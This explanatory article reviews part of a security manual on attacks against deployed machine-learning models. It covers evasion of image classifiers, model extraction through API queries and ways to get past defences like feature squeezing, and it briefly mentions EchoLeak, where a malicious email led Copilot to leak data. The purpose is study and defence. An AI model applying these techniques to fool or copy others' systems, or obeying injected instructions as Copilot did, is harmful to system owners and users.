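# John Sotiropoulos on evasion, model extraction and privacy attacks against deployed AI

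## Sotiropoulos, his book and what it means to attack a deployed model

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems that learn from data. Some attacks happen while developers are still building a model, and others happen after it is deployed, when an outsider can usually only send it inputs and see its outputs. That access is enough to make an image classifier label a plane as a bird, build a working copy of someone else's model, or learn something about the people whose records it was trained on. John Sotiropoulos, a cybersecurity practitioner, covers these attacks on deployed models in Part 3 of *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (2024), a hands-on manual of about 600 pages for security staff and developers.

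### The author and the book

When Help Net Security reviewed the book, Sotiropoulos was head of AI security at Kainos, a British IT company, and co-led two projects at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. The projects were the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software built on large language models, and the AI Exchange, a guide to securing AI systems in general. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's profile now lists him as founder of Deep Cyber Ltd, a director of the project, and chair of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers AI agents (language models that plan, use tools and act over several steps). He also wrote the British government's guide to implementing its code of practice on AI security, and he sits on the committee for securing AI at ETSI, the European standards body.

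Sotiropoulos previously worked as a developer, chief technology officer and chief architect, according to a 2025 OWASP conference biography, and his book reflects that experience of building systems. He has the reader set up a small AI service and then attack it in chapter after chapter.

The book has nineteen chapters in five parts. Part 1 introduces machine learning and ordinary security. Part 2 covers attacks on model development: poisoning (corrupting the training data), tampering with the model itself, and compromising the packages and ready-made models that developers take from others. In Part 3, chapters 7 to 10, Sotiropoulos turns to deployed models because adversaries "will not always have access to the model development process". Chapter 7 covers evasion, chapter 8 the theft of models, chapter 9 the theft of data and chapter 10 the techniques for keeping data private. His demonstrations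 use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks and defences, and TextAttack, a similar tool for text. Part 4, the longest with six chapters, covers generative AI, and Part 5 covers designing systems to be secure from the start.

Reviewers have liked the book but have not examined it very closely. Help Net Security's reviewer calls it "a serious reference for those charged with securing AI systems" and thinks it most useful to security leaders where Sotiropoulos sets out defences. But the reviewer's examples come mostly from other parts of the book, on poisoned data, backdoors, deepfakes and prompt-based attacks on language models. Adversarial training, a defence against evasion, is almost the only example from Part 3, so the review doesn't help much in judging how well he covers the theft of models or data. Packt, the publisher, displays thirteen customer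 ratings that average 4.9 out of 5. One of those readers likens the book to an encyclopedia for a company's AI team.

### From training to prediction

A model of the kind that Part 3 deals with is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers most often set them by supervised learning. They start from examples that carry the right answer as a label, run each one through the function, measure the error with a quantity called the loss, and nudge the parameters so that the loss falls. Write xᵢ for the i-th of n examples, yᵢ for its label, θ for the parameters and L for the loss. Training is then a search for the θ that makes the average loss

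(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Once the developers are satisfied, they freeze θ and put the model into service, and from then on it is a deployed model. The frozen parameters are a product of the training examples and can carry traces of them, which is why a model can leak data that its owner never meant to publish.

The running example in the book is ImRecS, a fictional image recognition service. Its first version uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to pictures, which Sotiropoulos trains on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 images in ten classes that include airplanes and birds. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so it enters the network as a list of 3,072 numbers. The network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. With invented figures, a photograph of an airliner might get 0.92 for airplane,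 0.05 for bird and very little for everything else. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

An attacker can learn more if the service returns all of that list. With all ten probabilities, they can see one fall from 0.92 to 0.88 after a small change to the picture. If the service returns only the word "airplane", they see no effect until the label changes.

Users reach the model only through an inference API, which takes an input, runs the model on it and returns the output. Inference means using a trained model on new data. In ImRecS, as Sotiropoulos describes it, a user uploads an image in a small web application, which sends it to the API, and both run on a Linux machine. An attacker can use the API in the same way as any other user, so Sotiropoulos places evasion at the inference stage, with the deployed model and its API as the targets.

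### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much the attacker needs to know. Sotiropoulos, discussing attacks that reconstruct training data, defines the white-box case as one where the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture, its weights and possibly the training data. In the black-box case, the attacker has no direct knowledge of the model's internals and must work from its outputs.

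In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the American standards agency NIST's reference classification of the field, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues make the same distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. They add a middle category, gray-box attacks, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resembles the training data. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to test how a system withstands the worst possible adversary.

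A white-box attacker does not have to break in to get a copy of the model. In chapter 7, Sotiropoulos has ImRecS replace its home-made network with ResNet50, a well-known image model that anyone can download ready-trained, and has the company's chief technology officer blog about the change. The attackers read the post and download ResNet50. Their access to the service is still black-box, but they presumably have the same weights on their own machine and can practise attacks there for as long as they like. Many companies build on public models, so a defender who assumes that outsiders see only outputs may be wrong.

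### Integrity, confidentiality and the word "privacy"

Security people traditionally sort threats by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sotiropoulos defines confidentiality as protecting data from unauthorised access, integrity as ensuring that only authorised parties can change it, and availability as keeping systems accessible to their users. He divides attacks on AI the same way. Poisoning, tampering and evasion compromise a model's integrity, while what he calls privacy attacks compromise confidentiality, because the attacker wants to get information out of the model rather than change it.

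Evasion does not violate integrity by the textbook definition, because the attacker alters a picture they are entitled to alter and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an integrity violation is deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly against its objectives and produce the predictions the adversary wants. Evasion meets this definition, and Sotiropoulos's grouping depends on this broader sense.

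Sotiropoulos lists model extraction, which means copying a model using its answers, as a privacy attack. He puts it next to model inversion (reconstructing training data, or typical examples of a class) and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data). Extraction also seems out of place here, since the victim is a company and the loss is intellectual property, but he is following the field's usage. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common word in traditional security, and explain that machine learning researchers have come to use "privacy" for secrets about both the model and the data. Within privacy attacks, they distinguish model privacy attacks from data privacy attacks.

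| Attack | Sotiropoulos | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | Integrity | Integrity or availability |
| Evasion | Integrity | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality (privacy attack) | Privacy, of the model |
| Model inversion | Confidentiality (privacy attack) | Privacy, of the data, under "reconstruction" |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality (privacy attack) | Privacy, of the data |

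NIST's scheme also includes energy-latency attacks on deployed models, which fall outside these headings. In such an attack, someone with only query access disrupts the service for other users, which is a breach of availability.

For Part 5, Sotiropoulos assembled a library of threats from the taxonomies of NIST, OWASP and MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques. He found that most of its entries had a one-to-one match in NIST's 2023 edition, and that mapping the library to the OWASP AI Exchange was also fairly straightforward, because there is broad consensus. His purpose differs from NIST's, so he adds classic cybersecurity threats and more detail on supply chains. He also leaves out many of NIST's subcategories, because too much detail can overwhelm the people who have to plan a real system's defence.

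The consensus is real, but it comes partly from a small group of people. Sotiropoulos co-led the AI Exchange, and Apostol Vassilev of NIST is now on the expert review board of Sotiropoulos's OWASP initiative on agents.

### Why ordinary security is necessary and falls short

The rest of the book depends on the argument in Chapter 3, where Sotiropoulos calls traditional cybersecurity "inadequate" against adversarial attacks. To make the case, he first secures ImRecS properly, then asks the reader to imagine that the service spots aircraft and alerts border guards, and that criminals want to slip past. The criminals cannot break in and tamper with the model. In his view, the controls protect the machines and files very well, but not the logic inside the model.

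An attacker might log in with a valid account and upload a malicious image of the right size and format over an encrypted connection. The malware scanner finds nothing because the image contains no malware, and the model file's checksum is the same before and after. Every control works as intended, but the service still misclassifies the image as a bird.

Ordinary security controls are still necessary. An attacker who can download the weights from a badly configured server does not need to reconstruct the model query by query, and can also use every white-box attack. Conventional security limits attackers to black-box access, at least when the model is not public. Sotiropoulos presents his method as an extension of existing practice, based on guidelines for secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

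The method starts with threat modelling, which means listing the ways in which someone might attack a particular system before choosing any defence. The next step is to rank the threats. In its simplest form, Sotiropoulos writes, the score for each is

risk = likelihood × impact

and the team works down from the highest. It then matches each mitigation to a standard security control where one exists, so that other engineers can check the design.

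The ranking depends on the system. For ImRecS as a border guard, evasion has a very large impact and membership inference almost none, because anyone can look up what CIFAR-10 contains. For a model trained on patient records, the order could well be reversed. Likelihood is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. Much of the research describes laboratory experiments, and a risk owner has little history from which to estimate the chance of a model extraction attack next year.

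Sotiropoulos relies on defence in depth, the security principle of layering protections so that others remain if one fails. Against evasion, he separates reactive measures, which detect and weaken an attack as it happens, from proactive ones, which harden the model beforehand. He suggests combining them, for example by using adversarial training and also cleaning up inputs as they arrive. He writes that no privacy technique is "a silver bullet", that each has to be weighed against the usefulness of the data, and that the choice should depend on the risks of the particular case.

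The benefit of layering defences depends on whether they fail independently. If one defence stops 90% of attacks and a second, independent one stops 90% of the remainder, only 1% get through. But an attacker who knows about both layers can look for a single input that defeats them together, and then the second layer may add very little. Vassilev and colleagues add that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can offer, and that developers adopt most mitigations because they appear to work, so a new attack can undo them.

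### The same attacks in his later work

Sotiropoulos's public work has since moved towards language models and agents. He and six colleagues wrote about OWASP's ten main risks for agents in the winter 2026 issue of the magazine *AI Cyber*. NIST hosts his slides of January 2026 under the title *Agentic Security*. Evasion of deployed models, extraction and inference attacks share one box, headed "Predictive AI & Machine Learning", on two of the 43 slides. Nearly all the rest concerns agents, with topics such as hidden instructions that redirect them, stolen credentials and poisoned memory.

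The slides are weak evidence that he now thinks the older attacks matter less, because the talk was about agents. When he added agents to his map of threats, he kept the older attacks on it in the same words. The concern with confidentiality also carries over, since the OWASP list for language models that he presents in the talk includes the disclosure of sensitive information. NIST draws a similar boundary. In Vassilev and colleagues' index, evasion and model extraction appear only under predictive AI, while membership inference also appears under generative AI. Sotiropoulos applies the boundary less strictly in his book, where chapter 16 covers replication, inversion and inference attacks on language models.

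Sotiropoulos also still makes his argument about ordinary security, though his subject has changed. One slide covers EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot was acting with the victim's permissions. He writes that zero trust, the practice of verifying every user and device instead of trusting those inside the network, still matters "but alone is not enough".

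## Evasion: making an image classifier mistake a plane for a bird

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input but not the model. Sotiropoulos introduces the idea with a well-known example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a little calculated noise. A person still sees a panda. His own demonstrations use planes and begin with the blog post in which ImRecS's technology chief announces the switch to ResNet50.

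### Practising on a copy

The post matters because attackers can best calculate the noise by working out how each pixel affects the output, which requires the network's weights. The attackers have downloaded ResNet50's weights, and if the service runs them unmodified, a picture that fools their copy will fool the service too. Sotiropoulos describes such attacks as white-box and gray-box, because the attackers know enough about the target to build a "shadow model" of it.

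"Nearly white-box" is a fair description, but the attackers' copy could differ from the ImRecS network in important ways. ImRecS might have retrained the network on its own pictures, or might compress uploads before classifying them. The copy in the demonstrations is also ResNet50V2, a revised version of the network with its own weights. If ImRecS runs the original, the attackers depend on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. They plan to perfect the pictures on the copy and then try them on the service. All the results Sotiropoulos describes come from the copy.

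In an untargeted attack, the attackers aim for any wrong label, which is the quick way to get past a plane detector. In a targeted attack, they aim for a specific label, here a bird, so that the output doesn't raise suspicion. They start with three photographs of planes, which the network labels "airliner", "wing" and "airliner". The network has 1,000 classes, including several for things that fly, so an untargeted attack can technically succeed by changing a picture's label to a similar class.

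### Measuring the change

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each number in the picture, and attackers limit its size with a norm. Take a perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0) on a picture of only four numbers. The four common norms measure it differently:

- L0 counts the numbers that changed: 3.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.5.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
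- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.2.

Sotiropoulos lists only L1, L2 and L∞, and mistakenly describes L1 as the features to alter. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) defines the count of altered pixels as L0, and the difference matters for one of his attacks below. An attacker with an L∞ limit may change every pixel slightly, while one with an L0 limit may change a few pixels completely. Researchers use both norms as a stand-in for what a person would notice, but neither measures it.

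### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). Whereas developers adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, an FGSM attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates how the loss changes with the input, and adjusts the input to increase it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only its direction, up or down, for each number in the picture. Every number then moves by exactly ε, so ε is also the L∞ size of the perturbation. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0*, the technical guide to ART, that the method needs only one gradient calculation.

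A toy case shows why tiny changes can do so much. Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, and adds up the results. A photograph scores +3, which the usual logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns into a 95% probability of "plane". The attacker now moves each input by ε = 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move is worth only 0.005, but there are a thousand of them:

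1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

The score falls to −2 and the probability to 12%. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.16. According to Xu and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed FGSM, suspected that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this linear model. ResNet50 usually takes 224-by-224-pixel images with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, so an attacker has far more small changes to add up.

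With ε = 0.01, Sotiropoulos got the classifier to label the first airliner a "warplane" without visibly changing the picture. He counts this as a success, although a warplane is still a plane and the label might make a border guard more suspicious. The classifier labelled the other two photographs "airship", which he considers useless to the attacker. Much larger values of ε produced more convincing mistakes but visibly altered the pictures.

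The effect of ε depends on the scale of the pixel values, and Nicolae and colleagues advise users to consider that scale when choosing ε. Sotiropoulos's code declares a range of 0 to 255. On that scale, saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase a change of 0.01, so his loading step presumably rescales the images first.

He then aimed FGSM at five bird classes and judged the attempt a failure. The classifier still labelled the first and third planes correctly or gave them the same wrong labels as before. It labelled the second a "shovel", an "alp" and, a few times, a "ptarmigan". A ptarmigan is a kind of grouse, so those few attempts did meet the scenario's goal of getting a plane classified as a bird.

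### Attacks that take many steps

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps. After each step, the attacker brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and recalculates the gradient. The attacker can therefore change direction as the network's response changes. On Sotiropoulos's plane image, ten steps of 0.001 with a limit of 0.01 gave a result similar to FGSM's.

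Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure. Xu and colleagues describe it as BIM with random starts, meaning that the attacker first moves to a random point within the limit and can repeat the search from several such points in case one fails. Sotiropoulos gives PGD a limit of 0.03 but keeps the ten steps of 0.001, which can change a pixel by at most 0.01. Without a random start, the search can use only a third of the limit. Nicolae and colleagues list the random start as an option that is off by default, and Sotiropoulos doesn't switch it on. He is therefore running BIM with his earlier settings, and a reader who tested a model this way would probably overestimate its resistance.

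The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes only selected pixels. At each step, the attacker calculates how every input value affects the probability of the target class, picks the pair of values that would raise that probability most while lowering those of the other classes, and changes both by a fixed amount. The attacker repeats this until the network gives the target label or the number of altered values exceeds a budget, so JSMA aims to control L0.

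JSMA was slow in the demonstrations but worked on all three photographs, both targeted and untargeted. Sotiropoulos reports that the classifier labelled the planes as birds, but for the last two of his five targets it returned house finch and junco where he expected junco and indigo bunting. The attack had in fact hit both targets. He had asked for classes 12 and 13, which are house finch and junco in ImageNet's standard numbering, so the mistake is in his list of names.

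His claim that JSMA alters only a select few pixels is harder to check. A setting called gamma limits the fraction of values the attack may change, and he set it to 1, which allows every pixel to change. The search may well have stopped long before that, but he doesn't count the altered pixels, so the demonstration is no evidence that the changes were sparse.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The attacker minimises

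‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) + κ, 0 )

where Z stands for the network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities, t is the target class and κ is a safety margin. The first term penalises large changes. The second falls to zero once the target's score beats every other score by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest value of c that still gives the target label.

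Sotiropoulos says that C&W works differently from the attacks that rely mainly on gradients. Its objective is different, but Nicolae and colleagues explain that ART minimises it by gradient descent, so the attacker needs the same access to the model. C&W was the slowest attack Sotiropoulos tried, taking 30 minutes per run on a workstation with a 48-core processor and an RTX 4090 graphics card. That would discourage an attacker who had thousands of pictures to alter, but would hardly matter to one who needed to alter a single picture of a plane.

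### Patches and words

An adversarial patch is a visible sticker that the attacker designs to dominate the network's decision. Because it doesn't have to be subtle, someone could print it and put it on a road sign or a car. Sotiropoulos imagines a car getting past a CCTV system that mistakes it for an animal. He generated a patch with "tabby cat" as the target and pasted it onto a photograph of a racing car. The network then labelled the car a Siamese cat, a fox squirrel or, with the patch in some positions, an airliner.

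He writes that patches, unlike the earlier attacks, do not need detailed knowledge of the model's gradients. An attacker can use this patch without that knowledge, but making it required the gradients. ART's method uses the whole model to improve the patch over 500 rounds, trying different sizes and rotations so that the patch still works when the sticker moves. An attacker without the model would have to make the patch on a substitute and hope that it also works on the real one. The test was also entirely digital, and it used a network that labels whole pictures, whereas a CCTV detector has to find objects within a scene.

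Text needs different methods because an attacker can't add 0.01 to a word as they can to a pixel value. Sotiropoulos uses TextAttack on two tasks: sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a passage is positive or negative, and language inference, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker swaps words or phrases and looks for the smallest edit that changes the model's answer, for example from positive to negative.

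Sotiropoulos demonstrates the image attacks on only three photographs of planes and one of a car, and he gives no success rates. His demonstrations show that these attacks can work on a well-known, undefended network. A risk owner would need to consult the research literature to learn how often they work or how much a defence helps.

### Cleaning up the input

Sotiropoulos suggests a layered defence against evasion, starting with input preprocessing, which alters each picture before it reaches the model to try to destroy the perturbation. One example is feature squeezing, from Xu and colleagues, and ART includes both of its main techniques. One rounds the colours to fewer levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system then compares the model's predictions for the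 original and squeezed versions, and rejects the picture if they differ too much. Against eleven kinds of attack, Xu and colleagues detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms.

The attackers in those tests did not know about the defence, however, and Xu and colleagues left attackers who adapt to it for later work. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested an attacker who knows both the model and the defence, and who keeps only perturbations that survive the squeezing. They fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 picture they attacked. Rounding the colours to three bits raised the average L2 distortion from 0.214 to 0.945, but the changes were still imperceptible. Median smoothing did not increase the distortion, which averaged 0.205.

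The detector that combines both techniques was not much stronger than colour rounding alone. Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and needed only slightly more distortion to beat them together than to beat the strongest one alone. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that turning up the settings of existing attacks was enough to get past the joint feature-squeezing detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

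These results are a reason for caution about layering defences, but they do not refute Sotiropoulos's advice. Warren He and colleagues combined weak defences, whereas Sotiropoulos proposes putting preprocessing in front of a model that adversarial training has already strengthened. Most of the protection would then have to come from the training.

### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Mathematically, they replace the average loss with the average worst-case loss:

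min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the perturbation within the limit that raises the loss most, and the developer's is the outer minimum, finding parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Aleksander Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. The developer runs the attack on a batch of pictures, updates the parameters on the results, and repeats this throughout training. Xu and colleagues note that adversarial training at least doubles the computation needed for training, and that it works best against attacks like those used in training.

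To measure this protection, researchers use RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. They attack each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and report the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally exclude defences that use randomness or hide the model's gradients, because these often make attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust.

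*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each of three L∞ tests, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much accuracy adversarially trained models lost on average on unaltered pictures, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

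| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.52 points |

Adversarial training clearly works, and it has improved since early 2022, when the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.56%. But an attacker with full access can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The training also makes models misclassify more unaltered pictures, which affects every customer even if nobody attacks.

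Adversarial training might also make ImRecS less accurate in fog, which a camera watching for planes at a border will see a good deal of. When Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across the different kinds of image corruption they use.

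The robust accuracies are also upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built sets of attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defended models under L∞. When they varied the permitted size of the perturbation, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. They add that a model that resists small changes across the whole image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which existing benchmarks do not cover. JSMA makes changes of the second kind, so training a model against PGD may not protect it against JSMA or a patch.

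The top three models in the table offer some support for layering. All use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method that developers add after adversarial training to suppress small variations in the network's internal signals. Amini and colleagues also designed an attack to get around it. The attack lowered the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network more than ordinary PGD did, but a significant part of the gain from MeanSparse remained. A second layer can evidently help when the first is already strong, though one adaptive attack by the method's own inventors is a modest test.

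### What a certificate guarantees

All of this evidence depends on the attacks that people have tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that, for a particular picture, no perturbation below a stated size can change the label, whatever method the attacker uses. Croce and colleagues make an exception to their rules for defences with such guarantees, and cite 2019 work by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues on randomised smoothing.

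The service adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The reason is that a small shift of the picture barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Since the service estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty. It also covers only the stability of the label, so a plane that the model already takes for a bird can have a certificate too.

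The guaranteed size, R, is usually small. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is about 0.64. An FGSM attacker who changes each of the 150,528 numbers in a ResNet50 picture by 0.01 makes an L2 change of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. This is about six times the guaranteed size, yet a person would struggle to see the change.

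## Model extraction: copying a model through its answers

The attackers in the plane scenario could practise on ResNet50 because ImRecS had chosen a model that anyone can download. When a company keeps its model private, an attacker can still try to build a copy from the model's answers to queries. In the process Sotiropoulos describes, the attacker sends carefully selected inputs through the inference API, records the predictions or confidence scores, and trains a new model on them. The attacker then repeats these steps, and the copy behaves more like the original with each round.

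Sotiropoulos gives four motives for extracting a model: to avoid paying for the service, to take the owner's intellectual property, to erode the owner's competitive advantage, or to prepare further attacks such as evasion. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, compares a stolen model used to prepare attacks to a training range, where attackers can look for weaknesses before approaching the real target.

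The attacker's motive affects what kind of copy they need. Suppose the original and the copy each label 90% of pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different pictures, so they disagree on 20% of all pictures. An attacker who only wants to stop paying for the original won't mind, because the copy is right just as often, but one planning an evasion attack would prefer a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original.

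### Recovering a model exactly

In the guide he wrote for the British government, Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, defines extraction as an attack that "recreates or approximates" a proprietary model. Recreating one exactly is easy if the model is simple enough. A logistic model with two features, x₁ and x₂, turns a weighted sum into a probability:

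p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The attacker wants the bias b and the weights w₁ and w₂. Taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the formula and leaves the plain sum b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Three queries are then enough:

| Input | Answer | Log-odds | Rounded answer | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.269 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.847 |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.847 |

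The first answer gives b = −1. The second gives b + w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 1. The third gives b + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 2. Copying a logistic model that used all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would take 3,073 queries, one for each weight and one for the bias.

An obvious response is to round the answers. If they are rounded to one decimal place, the attacker recovers the wrong bias (−0.847) and the wrong weights (0.847 and 1.695). But all three values have shrunk by the same factor, so the decision boundary, where the probability is exactly one half, is still the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. The copy is a little less confident than the original (0.845 instead of 0.881 for the input (1,1)) but gives the same label for every input.

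That is partly luck. If the third answer had been 0.76, it would have rounded to 0.8 and moved the boundary from x₁ + 2.15x₂ = 1 to x₁ + 2.64x₂ = 1, so the copy would mislabel some inputs. Even then, a patient attacker needs only extra queries to get around the rounding. In the original example, they can hold x₁ at 0, raise x₂ slowly and watch for the rounded answer to jump. It goes from 0.4 to 0.5 when the true probability is 0.45, at x₂ ≈ 0.400, and from 0.5 to 0.6 when it is 0.55, at x₂ ≈ 0.600. Between those points the log-odds rise by 0.401 over a distance of 0.201, which recovers w₂ = 2.

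Exact recovery is much harder for neural networks. The attack documented on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.extraction* page works only on two-layer networks that return raw scores. Each neuron in the first layer outputs zero until its input becomes positive, which puts a kink in the network's response. The attack searches for these kinks and calculates the weights from them.

An attacker can sometimes recover part of a much larger model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller language models, ada and babbage, for under $20, but not the rest of either network.

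### Copying by imitation

For larger models, attackers usually settle for a copy that behaves like the original. They collect inputs, have the target model label them, and train their own model on the results. This method can't be expected to reproduce the original's parameters. An experiment in cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), a post on a machine learning security blog, gave the attacker the same data, architecture and training procedure as the owner. Training twice still produced two different models because the starting values and the order of the examples were random.

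Two early attacks showed that an attacker needs to know little about the target's data. In Copycat CNN (2018), Correia-Silva and colleagues queried image classifiers with unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task, and kept only the top label for each. Their copies reached at least 93.7% of the originals' performance on three tasks, including recognising facial expressions, and at least 98.6% when they added some relevant pictures. They also copied Microsoft's commercial emotion recognition service, reaching 97.3% of its performance.

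*Knockoff Nets* (2019), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, uses the target's full list of probabilities. They copied four classifiers using 60,000 queries drawn from public photo collections, and the copies reached roughly 80% to 96% of the originals' accuracy. They also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image analysis service for as little as $30. ART includes both attacks, and its version of *Knockoff Nets* can choose pictures at random or adapt its choices to earlier answers.

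These percentages measure how often each model is right. They don't show how often the two agree, so they are better evidence for the threat of lost revenue than for the threat of evasion.

### How well it works on realistic targets

Atli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether extracting complex models was a "real threat or boogeyman". They reproduced the *Knockoff Nets* results, then changed the conditions. The attack did worse when the target's architecture differed from what the attacker had assumed, and when the API gave less detailed answers. The original experiments had been quite favourable to the attacker, because both sides started from networks pretrained on the same public pictures. But they found that a more realistic attacker, with data closer to the target's own, could still copy complex models and get past the known defences.

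More recent work suggests that researchers had underestimated these attacks. In *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber varied what the attacker knew and could do, and often matched or beat earlier attacks that had assumed a stronger attacker. Their attacks did not need millions of queries, even without suitable data. They also found that more accurate models are easier to copy faithfully, which is a problem for owners because accuracy is what they sell. A plausible reason is that a better model's labels follow the real patterns in the data, which a copy can learn more easily than another model's quirks.

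In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), Oliynyk and colleagues examined attacks that train substitutes for image classifiers and found no standard way of designing or evaluating them, which makes it hard to say which attack is best. One team may give its attacker pretrained weights and full probabilities, while another allows only labels, so a higher score may reflect an easier test. The paper proposes a common threat model and a framework for comparison, which would also help a company decide whether a published result applies to its own service.

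### Keeping copiers out

Sotiropoulos divides the defences into prevention, detection and "recovery", and follows the attack step by step. He lists firewalls, encryption and access control under prevention, along with two more specialised measures, model hardening and adversarial training.

Firewalls and encryption protect the model file and other customers' traffic, but they don't stop a paying customer from recording the model's answers. Access control helps more because it ties queries to an account and lets the owner limit them. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a *Knockoff Nets* attack with 60,000 queries would take two months. But an attacker with sixty accounts could finish in a day, and no usable limit would protect the logistic model that can be copied with three queries. RAND rates extraction as relatively easy without such limits, and Sotiropoulos's government guide lists rate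 limiting as a measure against misuse in general.

Hardening can include revealing less in each answer, by rounding probabilities or returning only the label. The work of Atli and colleagues supports this, and honest customers who need only the label lose nothing. It makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, since Copycat CNN succeeded with labels alone. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either, because it hides individual training records but leaves the model's general behaviour available to copy.

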